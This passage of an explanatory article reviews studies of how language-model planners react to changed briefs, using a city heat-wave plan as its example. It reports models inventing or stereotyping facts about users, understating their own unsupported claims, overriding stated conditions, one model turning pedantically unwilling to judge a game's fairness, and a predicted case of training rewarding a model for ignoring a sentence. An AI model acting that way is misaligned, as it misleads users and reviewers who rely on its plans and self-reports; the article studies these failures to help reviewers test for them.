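Ross and Lo then repeated the test with a web search tool. The model never used the tool when it was merely available, and searched for 0.7 per cent of clients when the prompt encouraged it to. For the main comparison, the prompt therefore required the model to search for interest rates, market performance and economic conditions.

Search made GPT-4o depend less on a single fact for cash and tax-advantaged accounts, and made almost no difference for fixed income. The paper's text says that concentration for equities rose by 16 per cent, but this contradicts its table. With a top share of 80.8 per cent, concentration is at most 0.808² + 0.192² = 0.69, which is lower than the 0.780 without search. A fall of 16 per cent would fit the table, so the text probably has the sign wrong. In the GPT-5.4 family, search increased dependence on a single fact in some cases and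 reduced it in others. With Mini, for example, the share of risk tolerance in equity decisions rose from 53.5 to 62.5 per cent.

Search also made the GPT-5.4 family's portfolios more similar across clients. Nano's average weighted Jaccard similarity rose from 0.33 to 0.42. Two judge models from other developers compared Nano's explanations for 100 clients with and without search. Although the portfolios had become less personal, the judges preferred the search version's explanations for relevance to the client's profile 87 per cent of the time.

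GPT-4o's portfolios had the lowest similarity, at 0.26, even though GPT-4o relied most heavily on risk tolerance. A generator can write very different plans for different clients based on a single fact, so variety among plans is weak evidence that it used the whole brief.

### Whether the concentration is a fault

Risk tolerance may deserve most of the weight. Ross and Lo cite an earlier study by Fieberg and colleagues, who tested 32 language models on 64 investor profiles. They found the same reliance on stated risk tolerance and considered it broadly appropriate under standard portfolio theory. Ross and Lo reply that people report their risk tolerance badly (they overestimate it when markets rise), and that a bold client may still be unable to afford a loss. These objections are sound, but they don't establish how much weight risk tolerance should get. Ross and Lo's study also includes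 no human advisers, whose recommendations might depend on it just as heavily.

High concentration is plainly reasonable in one row of the table, the one for tax-advantaged accounts. The menu includes a college savings plan, which a competent adviser would recommend mainly to clients who want to pay for somebody's education. GPT-4o seems to give good advice here. The education goal's share is 83.8 per cent, which produces a concentration of 0.70, nearly as high as for equities.

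Importance shares also make smaller influences look weaker than they are, so a low share doesn't mean the generator ignored a factor. In a random forest, importance is roughly proportional to the variance a factor explains, which grows with the square of its effect. Suppose equities rise in even steps by 60 percentage points over the four levels of risk tolerance, and by 22 points over the four investment timelines. If nothing else matters, the variances are in the ratio 60² to 22², or 3,600 to 484, and risk tolerance gets 88 per cent of the importance. The timeline gets only 12 per cent, even though it can change where 22 per cent of a person's money goes.

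GPT-4o's concentration of 0.780 suggests that the remaining weight was spread more thinly than that. With six other facts at about 2 per cent each, the same arithmetic implies that each could move equities by about nine points. That is more than "minimal", though the estimate is rough because it assumes evenly spaced effects that add up.

The shares can also understate rare but decisive uses of a fact. An adviser might consider debt only when it is so large that the client shouldn't own equities at all. If that applies to one client in fifty, debt gets a tiny share even though the adviser has handled it perfectly. A changed-assumption test would be more direct. It could add a very large debt to the profile of an aggressive client with a long timeline and no debt, then measure how many points move out of equities. Ross and Lo's profiles don't allow that comparison because any two clients differ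 in many ways.

All four models come from one company. Ross and Lo chose them to keep the training method and search tool similar, and they leave other model families to future work. The contrast between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 is probably the result that generalizes best. It shows that concentration can differ a lot between two generators given the same briefs and menu, so a city that found its old generator insensitive to a brief should test its new one too.

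### Requirements that arrive after the first plan

Ross and Lo's clients gave all their information at the start. In *Flex-TravelPlanner* (2025), Oh, Kim and Oh tested what happens when a requirement arrives after the generator has written a plan. They used 120 requests for group trips, each with a budget and one to three narrower requirements, such as a private room or Mexican food. The prompt contained all the prices, flights and restaurants, so a model couldn't fail for lack of information. The model received every requirement at once in one version, while in the others one or two came in later messages.

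These are the shares of plans that stayed within the budget, for requests in one message or two:

| When the budget arrived | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Together with everything else | 52% | 44% |
| First, with another requirement added later | 47% | 45% |
| Last, after the other requirements | 63% | 67% |

(The paper's text gives 52 per cent for Llama in the second row, where its table has 45.) The models did best when the budget was the most recent requirement they had been given. Their success with the narrower requirements varied much less, staying between 57 and 66 per cent in every version, including those with three messages. A room rule affects one booking, but every booking affects the total cost. A model can therefore meet a new request for Mexican food by changing one line of the plan, and exceed the budget without changing the line that states the budget.

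Oh and colleagues also tracked whether plans stayed within budget as they were revised. After a new requirement, 13 to 25 per cent of plans went from within budget to over it, depending on the model and the number of messages, and 4 to 11 per cent went the other way. Some of these changes are probably run-to-run variation, since the experiment didn't include rewrites without a new requirement for comparison. But variation alone wouldn't explain why, in all four comparisons, more plans went over budget than came back within it.

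In a second experiment, Oh and colleagues used 134 requests in which the new requirement was only a preference, such as a certain cuisine at least twice "if possible", and set the budget too low to allow it. The right response was to keep to the budget and drop the preference. GPT-4o did this in only 10.4 per cent of cases and Llama in only 5.2 per cent. GPT-4o satisfied the preference and broke the budget in 59.0 per cent of cases, and Llama did so in 61.9 per cent.

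The paper also describes revised requirements, such as a budget that falls from $1,700 to $1,500, but its experiments only add requirements, so that every request remains solvable. They therefore don't show how models respond when a reviewer changes a value in the brief. The later messages also test how well a model edits its own plan, which a reviewer avoids by using fresh sessions. The closest match to a reviewer's test is the first row of the table, where the models received every requirement in one message and still broke the budget about half the time. Both models are old, and current ones may do much better. A reviewer can still easily check for overspending by recalculating the total cost of every plan written after a target change.

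### Constraints the generator has to discover

*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 307 household tasks, such as removing the wrinkles from a suit. The constraints are hidden from the model at the start. It proposes a plan, is told which constraints the plan breaks, and tries again. Some constraints concern the world ("there is no iron at home") and others concern the user, who might worry about tools that produce high heat.

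The testers created the constraints by having several models write plans for each task, listing the tools in those plans, and prohibiting them. They repeated this for several rounds, so the constraints block the obvious solutions first and then their replacements. At the middle level of difficulty, a task averages about 20 constraints of each kind. The session ends when a plan breaks no constraints, when the model runs out of turns, or when two plans in a row break only constraints that earlier plans had already broken.

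A plan that meets every constraint can still be useless. Three judge models therefore rate it from 1 to 5 on whether the tools would be available, whether they would physically work as described, whether the plan would accomplish the task, and whether it is safe. The plan passes if its average rating is at least 4 on all four. These are the results for eight of the ten models at the middle level:

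| Model | Met all constraints and passed on quality | Met all constraints | Repeated violations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.75% | 89.58% | 0.39 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 61.89% | 85.34% | 0.64 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 43.32% | 90.23% | 0.46 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 42.35% | 67.75% | 1.33 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 35.53% | 76.97% | 1.36 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 34.53% | 91.21% | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29.32% | 83.71% | 0.65 |
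| Qwen3-32B | 17.92% | 80.13% | 0.80 |

The last column is the most relevant to plans that ignore their briefs, because it counts how often a model broke a constraint it had already been given. Even GPT-5 did this about four times per ten tasks, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash did it more than once per task. The first column is a broader measure. GPT-5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro repeated about the same number of mistakes and met the constraints about equally often, but GPT-5's final plans were good enough almost twice as often. Many of Gemini's plans evidently met the user's constraints but still didn't do the job well enough. A reviewer who checks only whether each new fact affected the plan would pass such plans.

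Forgetting explains only part of the failure. When Liu and colleagues added a list of all known constraints to every message, the share of tasks with a plan that met them typically rose by 5 to 15 per cent, but for three of the four models tested, the share that also passed on quality rose by less than 3 per cent. In another experiment, models whose plans met the constraints but fell short on quality received feedback on the weak points. The share of successful plans rose by around 10 per cent, but the share that met the constraints fell by about 20 per cent for two commercial models and about 40 per cent for two open ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that models focus on the latest feedback at the expense of earlier information, which would also fit the broken travel budgets.

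User constraints caused more trouble than world constraints when the testers tried each kind alone. This may be because "there is no iron" removes one tool, whereas a dislike of high heat also removes the hair dryer and the steamer, and the model has to infer that. The power cut in the heat-wave brief similarly requires the model to infer everything that needs electricity.

The scores don't show how often models ignore assumptions in general. There are unusually many constraints, chosen to block the easy solutions, so a model often fails because it couldn't find a workable plan. The sample includes no Claude models. Language models judged both the constraints and the quality, although human ratings agreed well with their quality ratings.

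### The pull of familiar problems

When a model fails on a short, easy problem that states all the facts, forgetting and difficulty can't explain the failure. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) attribute such failures to the problem's resemblance to familiar ones. Their test, RoR-Bench, pairs well-known puzzles in Chinese with altered versions that look almost the same but need a different solution.

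In one puzzle, a boat that travels at 15 km/h in still water sails downstream for eight hours on a 3 km/h current, and the solver must work out how long the return takes. The boat covers 8 × (15 + 3) = 144 km and comes back at 15 − 3 = 12 km/h, so the answer is 12 hours. In the altered version, the boat *drifts* downstream for eight hours, moving only as fast as the current, and covers 8 × 3 = 24 km. The return now takes two hours, but OpenAI's o1 model still answered 12.

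There are 158 pairs of text puzzles, and each model had five attempts at each one. The average scores, out of 100, fell sharply.

| Model | Original puzzles | Altered puzzles | Altered, with a guarantee that the text is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 26.3 |
| OpenAI o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 41.0 |
| OpenAI o3-mini-high | 86.0 | 24.9 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 80.9 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
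| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 26.8 | 35.4 |

The models did worst when altering a puzzle made it unsolvable. DeepSeek-R1 recognised this in 3 per cent of cases and o1 in 14 per cent. Another 57 pairs used images, mostly of visual effects such as optical illusions. GPT-4o scored 87 on the original questions and 15 on the altered ones.

The models may have taken the alteration for a typing error and answered the question they thought the user meant. People do this too, and it is often the right guess when a puzzle nearly matches a famous one. To test this explanation, Yan and colleagues told the models that the problem was correct and asked them to answer it as literally worded. The last column of the table shows the result. Across all the models, the average gap between scores on the original and altered puzzles shrank only from 52 points to 47, so correcting for supposed typing errors seems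 to explain a small part of it. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original puzzles from 82 to 44, partly because its answers became pedantic. For instance, it refused to judge whether a game was fair without a definition of fairness.

GPT-4o, which marked the answers, had the same weakness. Yan and colleagues had to tell it firmly not to question the answer key, because otherwise it would dispute the altered puzzle instead of marking the response. A language model that compares plans for a reviewer could have this weakness too.

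### Noticing a condition and using it

A model that gives the usual answer may have missed the change, or detected it and ignored it. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these cases using 164 altered mathematics problems and puzzles. In one, a story about breeding rabbits (the usual introduction to the Fibonacci numbers) has a pair that is "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits never changes. One model reinterpreted this as temporary infertility and calculated the Fibonacci numbers anyway.

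Jang and colleagues used a judge model to check whether the first 15 paragraphs of each piece of reasoning reflected the altered conditions. They then calculated how often the final answer was correct among the attempts that met this test. The table shows these rates for the puzzles, in models that can run with or without long written reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Took in the conditions, without / with long reasoning | Correct if so, without / with long reasoning |
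|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84% / 96% | 74% / 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 86% / 97% | 74% / 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89% / 80% | 80% / 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% / 94% | 70% / 69% |

With long reasoning, Qwen3-32B understood the conditions almost every time but still gave the wrong answer in most of those cases. Jang and colleagues call it *reasoning rigidity* when a model understands a condition but overrides it in favour of a familiar solution. Long reasoning usually made this worse in their tests, but it hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Flash, and for several models the differences on the mathematics problems were within the margin of error.

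The model's written reasoning sometimes shows how it comes to ignore a condition. In one pattern, *input distrust*, the model supposes that the user or a translator has made a mistake, as in the earlier typing-error explanation. For example, one puzzle stated that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic problem about moving discs between pegs, but the model decided that the "not" was an error and gave the Tower of Hanoi solution. In other cases, the model kept reinterpreting a simple condition until it fitted the usual problem, or used only part of the instructions.

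Jang and colleagues also told Qwen3-32B, in three different wordings, that the problem contained no typing errors. Its score on altered problems from a mathematics competition rose from 33 per cent to between 38 and 45 per cent, still well below the 75 per cent it scored on the unaltered problems. Cutting its reasoning short raised its score on the altered problems to 54 per cent but lowered its score on the unaltered ones to 31 per cent. The more familiar method is often right, so a change that makes the model less inclined to use it can also make the model worse at ordinary problems.

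### Later models

There seem to be no published reruns of RoR-Bench or of Jang and colleagues' test on models from 2026, but similar tests have found that models still tend to answer the familiar version of a problem. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 well-known riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which needs no trick to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9 per cent on the originals and 50.7 per cent on the altered riddles, while 100 people averaged 50.5 and 80.5 per cent.

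Fascendini and colleagues tested the role of memory directly by giving each model the first 40 per cent of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop between the two versions, so the weakness varies among recent models. None of the models used extended reasoning, which may change the results.

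Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested language models on atmospheric science in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*. GPT-5.5 with reasoning solved 97.6 per cent of 436 textbook problems, and changing the numbers or wording made almost no difference to any model's results. But even frontier models did poorly on tasks where a particular condition ruled out the standard method, and they often went back to that method despite explicit instructions. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of brainteasers, includes problems in which an unstated physical fact should override the usual answer. For example, walking usually makes sense when a destination is close, but someone who wants to use a car wash has to drive the car there. Models averaged 40 per cent accuracy on this category.

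Applying the puzzle findings to plans is an inference. An altered riddle closely resembles one famous text with one famous answer, whereas a heat-wave brief resembles thousands of plans that differ from one another. These studies don't measure how much this looser familiarity affects a long document. If the explanation does apply to plans, a generator should handle an ordinary change, such as a smaller budget, better than a change that contradicts the standard plan.

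A reviewer can test this with a brief in which the city's libraries have glass roofs and become hotter than the street. The usual plan puts cooling centres in libraries, and a generator that defaults to it might mention the roofs but open the libraries anyway. If it does, the reviewer can add a sentence to both briefs confirming that all the facts are correct, including the unusual ones, and run them again. If the cooling centres then move, the generator may have treated the glass roofs as an error. It is better to leave that sentence out of the first round, because it may change plans for reasons unrelated to libraries, as Gemini's sudden strictness about fair games suggests.

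## Plans that shift with what should not matter

A generator can also fail in the opposite way, by changing the plan because of something irrelevant to the task. For example, it might drop the home visits, and so change who gets help, just because the city moved the budget paragraph to the top of its brief. Reviewers look for such failures with control changes, which come in four main types.

| Type | Example in the heat-wave brief | How it can turn into a target change |
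|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "The electricity stays on" becomes "There will be no power cuts" | The new words promise more or less than the old ones |
| Reordering | The budget comes before the audience | The order of a list can look like an order of priority |
| Irrelevant detail | The libraries got new carpets in spring | The detail has a practical consequence that the reviewer missed |
| Fact about the user | The official who asks for the plan is 29 | The fact is relevant to this particular task |

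### Failure rates by type of change

The largest set of figures comes from the 560,000 tests in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers, which they selected from 1,024. They implemented 36 of these relations and used them to test GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2 on four short language tasks, such as answering a question about a passage or rating the mood of a sentence.

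The table shows how often the models failed under some of these relations. The answer should stay the same in the first six rows and change in the last three.

| Change to the text | Expected answer | Apparent failures |
|---|---|---|
| None (the same text again) | Same | 10% |
| An irrelevant sentence added at the end | Same | 11% |
| Sentences in another order | Same | 14% |
| Paraphrase | Same | 17% |
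| Synonyms | Same | 19% |
| A misspelled word | Same | 20% |
| Antonyms | Different | 27% |
| A negation added | Different | 27% |
| Keywords removed | Different | 39% |

Even sending the same text twice produced a "failure" in one case in ten, so adding the irrelevant sentence had little effect of its own, while rewording had a clearer effect. Small differences between rows mean little because the mix of tasks varies from row to row and some tasks were much harder than others.

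The models failed more often when the answer should have changed, but this comparison is rough. Cho and colleagues counted free-text answers as the same if their similarity was at least 0.8 and as different if it was at most 0.4, so a similarity of 0.6 would fail either way. Removing keywords can also leave enough text for the original answer to remain correct.

Of the failures the group checked by hand, 38 per cent were false alarms, and the most common cause was a faulty edit. One misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a reader might not recognise. Replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review leaves the answer to most questions unchanged, but could justifiably raise a mood rating.

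Repeating the test doesn't remove false alarms caused by faulty edits. The group ran all 99,099 failing cases nine more times, and 28 per cent failed in all ten runs. That share was 46 per cent for false alarms caused by faulty edits and 21 per cent for genuine failures. A faulty edit changes the question, so a good model will keep giving a different answer. A reviewer who gets the same surprising result from five plans should reread the edit before blaming the generator.

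Edits seem to be faulty less often when formal rules define them. *LGMT* (2026) derives its changes from first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties, so that each altered problem keeps its logical meaning. A check of sampled failures suggested that few were false reports, and the six models tested were still inconsistent. Nobody can translate a whole heat-wave brief into logic, so the reviewer, or preferably a colleague who hasn't seen the plans, has to read both versions and compare them.

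### Reasoning problems and model size

In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) tested longer answers. They gave seven models 19 multi-step science problems, each in eight versions. One version was unchanged. The other seven paraphrased the problem, reordered its facts, lengthened it, shortened it, gave it an academic setting, gave it a business setting, or added a comparison with another scenario or a common misconception (the *contrastive* version). The abstract describes all eight as preserving the meaning, but the paper later says that the contrastive version doesn't strictly do so.

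Each answer's score was the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of a reference solution. An answer counted as stable if its score differed by less than 0.05 from the score for the original problem. The table compares the three model families that the study included in two sizes. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model | Parameters | Stable answers | Average change in score |
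|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 30 | 79.6% | 0.049 |
| Qwen3 | 235 | 69.7% | 0.072 |
| Hermes 4 | 70 | 50.7% | 0.086 |
| Hermes 4 | 405 | 67.1% | 0.109 |
| gpt-oss | 20 | 27.0% | 0.211 |
| gpt-oss | 120 | 64.5% | 0.143 |

De Zarzà and colleagues' table supports the claim in their abstract that model size doesn't predict stability, but not their stronger claim that smaller models were steadier than larger ones in the same family. The smaller Qwen3 model was steadier on both measures, but so was the larger gpt-oss model, and the result for Hermes depends on the measure.

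The contrastive version lowered every model's average score, by between 0.09 and 0.45. Reordering the facts lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by 0.17 and the smaller gpt-oss model's by 0.27, while the academic and business settings made little difference to most models. If the contrastive result also holds for plans, a city should be careful about mentioning other plans in its brief, as in "Unlike last year's flood plan, this one must not rely on evacuation".

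Each model answered each version only once, at a temperature of 0.7, so run-to-run variation accounts for an unknown part of every change. The limit of 1,024 tokens may also have cut off some of the longer answers. Stability also doesn't guarantee quality. The smaller Qwen3 was the most stable model, but its answers resembled the reference solutions less (0.51) than those of the smaller Hermes (0.67), which was stable only half the time.

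### Searching for changes that unsettle a planner

Control changes can be combined, and there are soon too many combinations to try them all. *Adaptive stress testing*, which engineers have used on aircraft collision-avoidance systems, searches for the combinations that cause the most trouble. *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language models that drive a simulated car on a motorway. At each moment the model reads a description of the traffic and chooses to accelerate, slow down, carry on, or move one lane left or right.

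The tester holds one moment in traffic fixed and changes its description. The driving style can be cautious or aggressive, worked examples and small measurement errors can each be included or left out, and the details can appear in fixed or random order, which makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The tester can also remove any of four kinds of data (position, speed, acceleration and lane) as long as one remains, which gives 15 possible sets of data and 16 × 15 = 240 settings in all. With five decisions per setting, 20 traffic situations require 24,000 decisions, which Chakraborty and colleagues estimate could cost about $100 with a commercial model.

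They arrange the settings as a tree in which each branch adds one change, and explore it by *Monte Carlo tree search*.

1. The search follows a branch and adds a change, for example by removing the speed data.
2. The model makes five decisions from the new description.
3. The tester measures how much the five decisions differ.
4. The search receives a reward equal to the increase in that measure since the previous setting.
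5. It then tries the branches with high rewards more often, but continues to explore others.

One of their measures is *action diversity*. For each of the five possible actions, the tester calculates 1 − *Cₐ/N*, where *Cₐ* is the number of times the model chose action *a* in *N* decisions. The tester then multiplies the five results and divides the product by its largest possible value. Five identical decisions give 0, because one term is 1 − 5/5 = 0. Four decisions to slow down and one to change lane give (0.2 × 0.8) / 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.49, and five different decisions give 1.

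Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters chose three or more different actions in about 60 per cent of settings, Dolphin 3.0 in 52 per cent, and Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters in 24 per cent. All three are small models, so larger ones may well be steadier.

A shorter search of about 60 settings found nearly the same shares. Chakraborty and colleagues take this as evidence that the search is efficient. But if the search had favoured the troublesome settings, their share would have been clearly higher among the settings it visited than in the full set. For Qwen3, the share was between 18 and 27 per cent. A random sample of 60 settings would probably have done about as well on this measure, which is encouraging for a reviewer who has no search software and picks a few control changes at random.

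Changing the order of the details had a large effect on which action the models chose, and it also interacted with other changes. In one situation, with a cautious style and no examples, Llama chose three different actions in five tries. When the details came in random order, it slowed down all five times. When the lane data was also missing, it chose four different actions. With only five tries per setting, chance may explain part of this, but a design that changed one thing at a time wouldn't have tested random order and missing lane data together.

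Many of these changes aren't control changes. An aggressive driving style should affect the decision, and a driver without speed readings has a good reason to slow down. Chakraborty and colleagues expect some inconsistency but argue that engineers need to know where it occurs so that a safer controller can take over. The diversity measure also doesn't reflect whether a decision is right. A planner that always slowed down would score 0 in every setting, including those where it should change lanes.

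### When a user's identity matters

Facts about the user are the hardest control changes to classify. *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (Gan and Dong, 2026) tested how such facts affect film and music recommendations by GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-8B. Each prompt contained 25 items that a real person had liked. A second version added one sentence about the user's identity, such as "The user's profile: gender is female." Three more versions omitted that sentence and only reworded the instruction.

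Gan and Dong measured how far each list of 20 recommendations was from the original list. Identical lists scored 0, and differences near the top counted more. For films recommended by GPT-5.6 Terra, the distance was 0.571 with the identity sentence, but 0.495 with rewording alone. Across both kinds of recommendation and all three models, the distance was 0.45 to 0.61 with rewording alone and 0.03 to 0.08 higher with the identity sentence. Gan and Dong didn't rerun the original prompt, so some of the effect of rewording may be run-to-run variation.

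The direction of the change is more informative than its size. With all three models, and for both films and music, the identity sentence moved the recommendations towards what was typical of the user's group. Each item had a score from 0 to 1 for how much more popular it was in that group than among all users, and the identity sentence raised the list's average score by 0.055 to 0.068.

Gan and Dong count this movement as drift because the person's history hadn't changed. This assumes the identity sentence is irrelevant, which one could dispute, since twenty-five films don't reveal everything about somebody's taste and age might help to predict the rest. The study reports how well the lists with the identity sentence matched what people later liked, but not how well the lists without it did, so it can't show whether the sentence made the recommendations worse.

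In a recommendation, the user and the audience are the same person, but in the heat-wave brief the user is an official and the audience is the residents. The official's age should never affect the plan, whereas the residents' age matters because it affects how dangerous the heat is for them. A detail can also be relevant to only some parts of a plan. If the brief adds that many residents speak Portuguese, the leaflet and the phone calls should change, but the choice of libraries should probably stay the same. The added detail is then a target change for the leaflet and the calls, and a control change for the libraries.

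### Facts that the generator invents

A plan can respond strongly to its audience and still rest on things that nobody told the generator. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people and set six tasks, including a weekend itinerary, a birthday gift and a description of the person's flat. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted 143,616 claims about these people into four classes. Applied to a heat-wave plan for outdoor workers, the classes might look like this:

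- *Grounded*: the workers are outdoors, as the brief states.
- *Reasonable*: they are away from home during the day, which follows by one step of common sense.
- *Stereotype*: many of them can't read the local language.
- *Fabricated*: most of them work at the harbour.

Stereotyped and fabricated claims together made up 35 to 49 per cent of the total, depending on the model. By task, the share ranged from 27 per cent for gifts to 59 per cent for the flat. A person labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's answers and agreed with the judge in 95 per cent of cases on whether a claim had enough support.

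The high rates are partly due to the tasks. Describing a stranger's flat from three facts requires guessing, and a city's brief contains far more information. But most briefs describe their audience in only a few words, so the same behaviour could appear in a plan.

This makes a target change harder to interpret. Suppose the reviewer switches the audience to outdoor workers, and the new plan replaces the leaflet with picture cards because the workers supposedly have trouble reading. The plan looks carefully tailored, but the reason for the cards isn't in the brief. The reviewer should trace each new element to a sentence in the brief, or to one obvious inference from it. Picture cards may still be a good idea, and the city can find out whether the workers need them.

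Asking the generator which facts it made up is a poor substitute. Qwen3-8B labelled 13 per cent of its own claims as unsupported, while the judge labelled 49 per cent that way. Sun and colleagues also found that the models that flagged the fewest of their own claims tended to make up the most, although with only 12 models this pattern could be due to chance.

### Settling relevance before the test

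Suppose the reviewer adds "Many of the residents keep pets" to the heat-wave brief as a control change, assuming it is irrelevant, and the new plans open two libraries to animals. The reviewer would record a failure, even though the new plans may be better than the old ones, because some people won't leave home without their dog.

If the reviewer decides whether a detail is relevant only after reading the plans, either result can count as a success for the generator. The reviewer can call pets relevant if the plans change, or a distraction that was rightly ignored if they don't. The written prediction should therefore cover added details too, and somebody who knows the residents can help in doubtful cases. Details that remain doubtful make poor control changes. New carpets in the libraries are a better choice because it is hard to think of a heat-wave measure that depends on them.

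The decision matters even more to a developer who wants to train a generator to be steadier. De Zarzà and colleagues propose training that rewards a model directly for giving the same answer to equivalent texts. Consider two edits to the same sentence of the brief:

- "The electricity stays on" becomes "The power stays on."
- "The electricity stays on" becomes "The electricity fails on day two."

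Both edits change a few words in one place. If the training contains only pairs of the first kind, the generator can get the full reward by paying less attention to that sentence. It would then ignore the second edit too, and the training would not penalise this. The developer can prevent this by including target changes and rewarding the generator only when it leaves the plan alone after the first edit and changes the right parts after the second.

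None of these studies trained a generator in this way, so the loss of responsiveness is a prediction. Gan and Dong's attempts to correct their lists offer some indirect support. When they moved down items popular with everybody, the share of lists with at least one item the person later liked fell from 84 to 74 per cent, and the pull towards the group's typical items grew slightly. They also tried moving down items popular in the user's own group, with a smaller adjustment for people whose history was already typical of that group. This cut the pull by 62 per cent and raised the share of lists with a liked item to 88 per cent. The first, cruder correction had removed items that suited the person along with those that suited only the group.

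## What passing or failing the test shows

In the earlier example, all five power-cut plans kept the daily phone calls, and none added home visits. The obvious conclusion is that the generator ignored the power cut when it planned how to reach people. But part of a plan can stay the same after a target change for any of three reasons:

- The generator ignored the assumption. The calls stay because they are in every heat-wave plan it writes.
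- The assumption doesn't bear on that part of the plan. The leaflet's advice to drink water is the same with or without electricity.
- The plan already allowed for both cases. The original plans might give everyone on the register a power bank that keeps a phone working for two days.

### Telling the explanations apart

Testing the original plan against a power cut on day two takes less work, because it needs no new plans. If the plan's calls stop and nothing replaces them, the power cut clearly matters and the plan didn't allow for it, so the AI probably ignored it. If staff can still reach people, the reviewer checks whether that part of the plan needs no electricity or has a backup.

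A plan that survives the power cut may still come from a generator that ignored it, because the generator might include power banks by default. A more extreme change to the brief helps check for this. Suppose the power fails in the first hour and stays off for a week, while the mobile network runs on its own backup power. The power banks run out on day three, so a generator that uses the assumption must find another way to reach people.

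| Explanation | The old plan if power fails on day two | New plans for a week without power |
|---|---|---|
| The generator ignored the assumption | The calls fail (or survive by luck) | The calls are still there |
| The assumption doesn't bear on this part | The leaflet's advice still works | The advice rightly stays the same |
| The plan allowed for both cases | The calls continue on power banks | Contact changes because the power banks run out |

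The results can be mixed. If the calls stay in the plan for the day-two power cut but disappear for the week-long one, the generator can use the assumption but didn't work out what a shorter cut does to phones. The plan is still wrong, but the city may be able to fix it by stating in the brief that phones will fail.

The extreme version can't replace the original test, because a week without power is a disaster and the generator may simply switch from its default heat-wave plan to its default disaster plan.

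### Responsive and sound are different things

A plan that changes after the power cut may still be a bad plan, and one that doesn't change may be a good one.

| | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive | From day two, staff visit the addresses on the register and open stone churches that stay cool | From day two, the plan sends residents to hospitals because they have generators, which fills the space that heatstroke patients need |
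| Unresponsive | With or without a power cut, every plan includes visits and cool stone churches | With or without a power cut, every plan relies on phone calls and air-conditioned libraries |

The test shows which row a plan belongs to, but somebody has to judge the measures to choose the column. A specific prediction helps with this judgment, because the reviewer predicts only changes that seem sensible. But the hospital plan would satisfy the prediction "cool rooms that need no mains power", and the reviewer would discover the problem only by thinking about what the hospitals need.

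The sound plan that stayed the same when its assumptions changed is safe to use in a power cut, but the AI may write the same plan for a city where it doesn't fit.

### What a contradiction proves

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested AI systems for contradictions in chess, forecasting and legal judgments, which can be done without knowing the correct answers. They used metamorphic relations as rules. If a system breaks a rule, at least one of its answers is wrong, but the rule doesn't show which.

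Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human, rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game, so the rating should stay the same. In a test on 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.1 in 6.1 per cent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent. In one position from a master-level game, Leela's estimated chance of winning was 68 per cent, but it fell to zero after the program's own recommended move. Giving the program eight times as much search cut the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

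The forecasting tests used GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both now old. The table shows how often their forecasts broke each rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording the question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts move only one way over time (the 100-metre record can't get slower) | 42.0% | 16.0% |
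| Bayes' rule: *P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A)* | 68.6% | 58.8% |

When Fluri and colleagues repeated identical questions, run-to-run variation accounted for less than a fifth of the large violations of the rewording rule.

In the legal tests, researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then made each suspect's criminal record better or worse and asked again. In 78 cases (5 per cent), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. A separate model judged whether cases involved a human rights violation. When it had found none, rewording the fact it weighted most reversed the judgment half the time.

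Leela shows that a system can give contradictory answers and still be excellent overall. Passing the test doesn't show that a system's answers are right, either. The bail decisions were fairly consistent, probably because the model could apply a simple rule to a few facts, but such a rule can produce the same error every time.

A failed prediction about a plan is weaker evidence of an error than a broken rule of probability, because the reviewer's prediction may be wrong. A few predictions are almost as strict as those rules. If the phone service works the same way in both plans, it can't cost less for 8,000 people than for 4,000. If the costing for 8,000 is lower, the reviewer can tell that at least one costing is wrong without knowing the correct cost.

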